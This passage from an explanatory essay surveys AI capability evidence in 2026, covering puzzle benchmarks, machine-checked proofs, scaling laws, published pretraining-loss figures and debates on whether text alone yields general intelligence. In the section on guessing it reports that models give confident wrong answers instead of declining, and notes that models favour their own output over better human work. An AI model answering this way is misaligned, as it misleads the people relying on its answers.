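GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves on 96% of the levels than the median person who finished the level, out of about 500 members of the public. The comparison slightly favours the model, which could keep written notes while the people had no scratch pad. In its notes, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the position of each object, the rules and the planned moves. One entry gives the turn number and the player's coordinates, and says that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. These notes are close to the explicit record of a situation that Marcus said GPT-2 lacked and that SHRDLU had in 1970.

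ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, since the games are small and follow fixed rules. Developers had also known the format for months and could have trained on similar games, even though the test games were private.

### Proofs of open problems

Contamination of the training data cannot explain a correct answer that nobody had found before. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann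 Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

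GPT-2 could not draw the right conclusion from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C". Lean's checker rejects a proof if a single inference is wrong, however plausible the wording. The results therefore refute the claim that systems built on language models can only repeat or recombine what people have written. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because a system can make many failed attempts and keep the one that passes the checker. Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well. A computer can reward every correct proof during post-training, which no program can do for stories about dinner parties. The gap between words and things also matters least in mathematics, since a mathematical term gets most or all of its meaning from definitions and their consequences.

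### Work, judgement and guessing

Results are more mixed outside mathematics. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed wrong and ambiguous answers from 15 popular tests and found that the best models of early 2025 still failed some elementary problems. Errors in an answer key can hide such failures, because nobody can tell whether a model's last few wrong answers are its own mistakes or the key's. By November 2026, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thought that the remaining gaps between models and experts no longer involved simple errors or hallucinations, and were therefore harder to describe.

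Epoch AI, a research group, looked for gaps in models' abilities by giving them its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% of the marks. In an earlier attempt by a colleague, AI had failed every task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

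These are failures of judgement, very different from losing track of where someone's dry cleaning is. A model may understand every sentence it has written and still be unable to tell which of its findings matter. Many capable new employees would have the same trouble, so the test is poor evidence about whether models grasp what words mean. It is better evidence about how far the success in mathematics carries over to work that a program can't check.

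Guessing is more closely related to the old complaints. When GPT-2 could not work out where the clothes were, it named a place anyway. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). The company's other tests that autumn found rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, 2026).

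Each percentage is a share of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. If a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions. At a rate of 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers. A model can lower its rate by declining more often, including on questions it would have got right, so a low rate does not show good knowledge. Still, the difference between 59% and 4% among models of the same generation suggests that guessing depends largely on how a developer trains a model. If training rewards correct answers and penalises a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", a model does better by guessing.

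### What changed between the models

"My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", Alexander's 2022 post, gets its best support from the step from GPT-2 to the first GPT-3. Both were base models of similar design, but GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters. GPT-2 answered that there were seventeen frogs on the log, and GPT-3 answered seven. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 on far more text, so even this comparison doesn't isolate size. The model that Alexander tested in 2022 is weaker evidence. He described it as a bigger GPT-3, while Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. Its correct answer about the dry cleaner's may owe more to that training than to size. Marcus complained in 2023 that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, architecture or training data, so outsiders could not know what explained its success.

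Some of the old failures clearly needed something other than a larger model. The early Winograd systems had extra training on pronoun problems. OpenAI's o1-preview could join the second letters of words, which GPT-4 could not, after post-training taught it to write out intermediate steps. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are the clearest example, because the same model went from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Much of its failure was one of performance, since the model already had the competence.

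Other failures have returned in new forms. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, advised walking to a car wash under some instructions and driving under others, a failure in the kind of practical reasoning that Marcus and Davis tested in 2020. GPT-5.4 could order a shuffled line of 1,024 people almost perfectly, but did worse with 2,048 when some of the statements ran backwards. Marcus was right that such cases would keep turning up. He was wrong to say in 2022 that nothing qualitative had changed, if that implied that nothing would, because finding a failure now takes longer puzzles or odder circumstances than a question about two trophies on a table.

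To learn which change removed a failure, researchers need to compare models that differ in only one respect. Berglund and colleagues came close to this when they tested the reversal curse on models of very different sizes and found that size made no difference. The companies that build the strongest models have no reason to run such a comparison with their products. They improve the data and the training method and increase the amount of computation at the same time, then release the result as a new model.

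## Whether more data alone can produce general intelligence

Because companies change the data, the training method and the amount of computation together, the record of old failures cannot show how much of the progress came from data. Some researchers nevertheless expect that scaling up will lead to general intelligence, the ability to learn and carry out most of the intellectual tasks that people can. The idea that text alone will get there combines three claims:

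- More text lowers a model's loss.
- Lower loss brings broader ability.
- Text is enough, without any other source of learning.

The evidence for the claim about loss is strong. The evidence about ability is mixed, and hardly anyone has tested whether text is enough, so a reader can accept the first claim and doubt the others.

### What ten times more text does to the loss

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict loss from a model's size and the amount of text and computation used to train it. At DeepMind, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted

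L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with endless text, because nobody can always know which word a writer will choose. The other two terms are the penalties for limited size and limited text.

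Training on ten times more text multiplies the last term, the text penalty, by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52, which cuts it by 48%. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by 48%. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model the law is named after, which DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Training tokens | Text penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.94 |
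| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| 140 trillion | 0.045 | 1.82 |

The predicted loss falls by about 4% with the first tenfold increase in data and 2% with the second. Small changes in loss can still matter. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla, which took about as much computation to train, scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

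One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens. A model that can predict only that a small number comes next in the trophy sentence has a loss of about 2.3 on that token. If one token in 30 were like this and a model learned to predict them all, its average loss would fall by about 0.08, as much as Chinchilla's would fall with ten times more text.

The constants are reported more precisely than they are known. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, refitted the formula to data they recovered from a chart in the original paper and got a β of about 0.37, at which ten times more text removes 57% of the penalty. Both fits also assume fresh text of the same general mixture. The formula has no term for choosing text better or for training more efficiently, and both matter a great deal.

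### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted the estimate for differences in quality and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. They expected the largest training sets to reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032.

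A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training sets grow by a factor of about 2.4 each year. At that rate, training sets would be twenty times larger after about three and a half years, in late 2027.

The Chinchilla formula predicts little gain from the last tenfold increase in public text. The text penalty is about 0.07 at 30 trillion tokens and 0.04 at 300 trillion, so the loss would fall by only about 0.03. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever compared data to a fossil fuel, since there is only one internet, and predicted that pretraining as the field knew it would end.

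These estimates leave out private text, images, video and text written by models. Model-written text is a doubtful substitute for human-written text if developers use it carelessly. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. But Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by adding conclusions that a model had drawn from its own training documents, so model-written text can make existing information easier to use even when it adds no new facts.

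### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the boldest version of the claim that lower loss brings broader ability in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay published in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Branwen argued that intelligence needs only simple neural units and learning rules, applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. The main evidence was that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from examples in its prompt, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do.

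Branwen accepts that neural networks tend to learn the easiest solution. Parts of a network that memorise answers learn fastest, so a small model trained briefly will rely on them. But there are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, over 300,000 times the number of tokens in the estimated stock of public text, so no model could store every sum. As the training text includes more sums, a memorised table has to keep growing while a rule for adding stays the same size, so the rule eventually becomes the simplest way to predict the text.

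Prediction could plausibly produce a general ability, but only if the data contain cases that the shortcut gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues' taxi models did not learn to handle detours from more routes of the same kind, and the reversal curse persisted in a larger model.

### Sudden gains

Loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, but abilities sometimes seem to appear all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every three-digit addition problem wrong, while the largest got about 80% right.

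Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) asked in their title *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* and blamed the scoring. Suppose that a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁴:

| Chance of each digit | Chance of the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 81% |

As language models grow, they get steadily better at predicting each digit of a sum, but their scores on a test that gives no partial credit stay near zero and then rise rapidly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for nearly correct sums, scores improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

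Their analysis explains many of the jumps, but Du and colleagues (2024) disputed that it explains all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. Models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size, which supports the idea that loss is what matters for models trained in similar ways.

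The dispute matters more for forecasting than for usefulness. A bank needs every digit of a sum to be right, so a sudden rise in fully correct answers is a real improvement for the bank, even if a researcher could have predicted it from accuracy on individual digits. Forecasts of ability from loss remain poor. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

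### The loss figures of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Leading companies had usually kept such figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one large predictor, and that tracking progress in training better predictors is therefore key to understanding how AI advances. He proposes using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

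OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. The unit, log-perplexity, is another name for the average penalty per token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% (e^−0.99) to 47% (e^−0.761). These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's floor of 1.69, which is much higher because it is for different text.

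Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the testing organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Under the Chinchilla formula, the fall should slow. Even if a developer multiplied the text by ten every year, the yearly fall in loss would shrink from 0.078 to 0.041 and then to 0.021. A faster fall therefore requires either resources that grow ever faster or a change in the formula's constants, which means better training.

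More public text is an unlikely explanation, since the amount available did not suddenly grow in February 2026. Other explanations fit better, and several may be true at once.

OpenAI may have been catching up. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and accumulated computing power at once. If so, the earlier slope was unusually low because it included a flat period, and the steep improvement will not last. The dates fit this account, which gw presents as the leading explanation but not as certain.

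Training has also become more efficient. The company Magic says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computation. Anthropic's figures also suggest greater efficiency. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's disclosures. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes the growth in ability mainly to better algorithms, but says developers still need a lot of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

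The mixture of training text may have changed, and a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily predicting anything else better. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection. Ivanov tested it on open models from 2025 and 2026 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, and found much the same relation between loss and ability whether loss was measured on code, web text or other material. That is reassuring about using loss as a measure, but OpenAI's training mixture is still unknown.

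Finally, the bend in the curve may be partly an artefact. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison of the oldest models with the rest. Anthropic's figures, measured on different data, make it less likely that the bend is entirely an artefact. The loss of its models fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.054 in the following 21 months, counting its best unreleased model. This acceleration is much milder than OpenAI's.

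### Equal loss and unequal ability

The published figures also make it possible to check whether ability follows loss. Anthropic scored OpenAI's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reports these results:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
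| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it scored 12 points lower. The main difference is that o3 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training does not affect pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

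Loss still affects ability. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model, so better prediction probably explains much of that gain. Ivanov tried to separate the effect of loss from other influences in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models had the same loss, ability still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the best open models' overall rate of improvement (range 35% to 75%). Roughly half the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models.

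The timing of recent progress is further evidence for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both jumps could have the same cause, with each marking the point at which the company began large-scale training on reasoning.

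Epoch AI cautions that several things changed at once in those months, since developers also let models use more computation before answering. One of its four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML tests models on unusual programming problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the training improved performance on the kinds of task it rewarded more than it improved general ability.

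Loss fell faster in 2026, but the index did not rise equally fast. METR suggested a reason on 5 December: models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better predictor does not always gain as much from longer reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis.

A model's loss can also, in principle, be a poor measure of its ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to every word containing that letter, but it could be as capable as any other model in everything else.

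### Why current systems do not test text alone

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, often cited in arguments about whether language models can become generally intelligent, are poor evidence of what training on text alone can produce. Such systems also learn from images, go through post-training, and run with tools and long stretches of reasoning. The mathematics results of 2026 depended on several of these additions, so they are evidence of what the combination can do.

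Post-training on results that a computer can check gives a model information that its training text may lack. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, a computer runs them, and seven work. That result comes from running the programs, not from anyone's description of them. It is a narrow form of feedback from the world, similar to the unit tests that Bender and Koller counted as partial grounding.

A fair test would measure the abilities of base models trained only on human-written text, with no post-training, as the models and their training text grew. Base models are hard to judge this way because a poor answer may reflect only the prompt. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is indirect evidence that lowering the loss without reasoning training was not the fastest way to improve ability in 2025, but it does not show that this approach has a limit. Pachocki could also answer that reinforcement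 learning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. Raschka suggests this when he writes that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

Most defenders of scaling do not propose training on text alone. Branwen's essay proposed varied experience and called GPT-3's web pages a single impoverished kind of data. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he had believed since 2017 that clever techniques matter less than a few factors: computation, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and a training goal that can make use of more of each. He counts predicting text as one such goal and reinforcement learning as another.

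### LeCun's count of bytes

LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data, argues that text is too thin a source. His best-known argument compares the training text of a large model with what a four-year-old has seen:

- **Text:** 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 trillion bytes
- **Sight:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes a second ≈ 115 trillion bytes

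A small child has taken in somewhat more data through the eyes than a large model gets from its training text. From this, LeCun concludes that text will never be enough for human-level intelligence, and that machines must learn how the physical world behaves by watching it.

The figure for sight is rough. It assumes that two million nerve fibres from the eyes each send about one byte a second, and in early 2024 LeCun used a rate ten times higher. The comparison also gives sight only a small advantage. The entire estimated stock of text, 300 trillion tokens, would come to 900 trillion bytes, nearly eight times the child's total, so if the number of bytes were what mattered, a large enough collection of text would surpass what the child sees.

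But raw bytes can be highly redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing after the first glance. Text is repetitive too. At a loss of 1.8, a good model leaves only about 2.6 of the 24 bits in a 3-byte token unpredicted. The gap between what people receive and what they use is far larger. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, reflects only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 16,000 hours yields 72 million bytes, over a million times less than LeCun's figure. A child may learn a good deal that never shows in behaviour, so this figure is no better as a measure of learning, but the difference between the two shows how little we can conclude from byte totals.

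People blind from birth are another problem for the argument, since they get none of those 115 trillion bytes and still learn language. As when Marcus used the same example, this suggests that learning language does not require sight, but it may still require some other kind of experience.

LeCun's argument is stronger if it concerns the kind of data rather than the amount. People rarely write down how a wet glass slips in the hand or how far a chair tips before it falls, because readers already know. More text of the same kind would do little to fill such gaps. This fits the finding that models' ratings of words match people's less closely for smell, touch and movement. The argument gives reason to expect weakness in physical skills, but much less reason to expect it in law, programming or mathematics.

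### Learning from consequences

Defenders of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It argues that general methods that use more computation always end up beating methods built on human knowledge. But in an interview with Patel in September 2025, Sutton said that language models are not a clear example of the lesson, because they depend on a vast store of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

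Sutton objects to the training task, because a model that predicts text learns what a person would say next, whereas an animal predicts what will happen if it acts, finds out whether it was right and adjusts. He thinks next-token prediction gives a model no goal in the world, and so no standard for judging one response better than another. Patel suggested that imitation might still supply a good starting point for later learning from experience. Sutton answered that a starting point is a guess about the truth, so a system with no access to the truth can't have one.

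That reply goes too far. Text is full of reports of what happened, and a model that predicts the end of a chemistry article has to predict the result of an experiment it never ran. The Othello network also learned to represent the board from moves alone, though its training never rewarded it for winning. Sutton's point is stronger against the way current models operate after release. If an agent finds on Monday that a file has moved, its parameters don't change, so it can use that information on Tuesday only if it recorded the move in its notes.

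Since 2024, developers have moved partway towards Sutton's view by training models on checkable rewards. When asked about models that win medals in mathematics competitions, Sutton said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. The results of 2026 are therefore compatible with his view, although they also show how far a system first trained by imitation can go.

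Sutskever's remarks to the same interviewer in November 2025 are more striking, because he had once argued that perfect prediction would amount to understanding. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and a person to a student who has practised for 100 hours, done nearly as well and will have the better career. He also described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

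The usual reply is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement. But reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have shaped them much, and people still learn them quickly and reliably, so he suspected that people have a better way of learning. Amodei answered in the 2026 interview that pretraining lies somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning, so comparing it with one person's lifetime is unfair. By that account, the right comparison is between a person learning something new and a trained model learning it from a prompt.

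Neither man's view conflicts with Sutskever's earlier claim, which was about perfect prediction. No amount of text will produce a perfect predictor, and what matters is how an imperfect one uses the text it has seen. The BabyLM models fit his complaint, since they learned grammar from about as many words as a child hears but learned little about meaning. The 2026 results only partly count against it, because a model that proves a theorem after practising on millions of problems is very capable but may still learn slowly.

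### What researchers expect

Surveys have asked about these claims, with different wording each time. In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which they reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* The main results come from 327 of the 480 respondents, those who had published at least two papers with the field's main association in the previous three years. They were about 5% of those who qualified, and they chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

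Researchers in one survey split 51% to 49% on whether some model trained only on text, with enough data and computation, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". When a similar statement allowed other kinds of data, such as images, 67% agreed. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language technology, given the resources that could exist this century. When asked to guess that result, respondents predicted on average that 47% would agree.

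The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, received 475 responses to a survey for a report that its presidential panel published in March 2025. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Of the respondents, 67% worked in universities and 53% were in North America.

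Both surveys came before the loss figures and the mathematics of 2026, and the AAAI sample contained relatively few people from the companies that train the largest models. The headline percentages also depend on how respondents read the wording. In early 2025, "current AI approaches" could mean pretraining on more text, or it could also include reinforcement learning, images and tools. A respondent who expected the combination to succeed but was sure that text alone would fail could honestly have given either answer.
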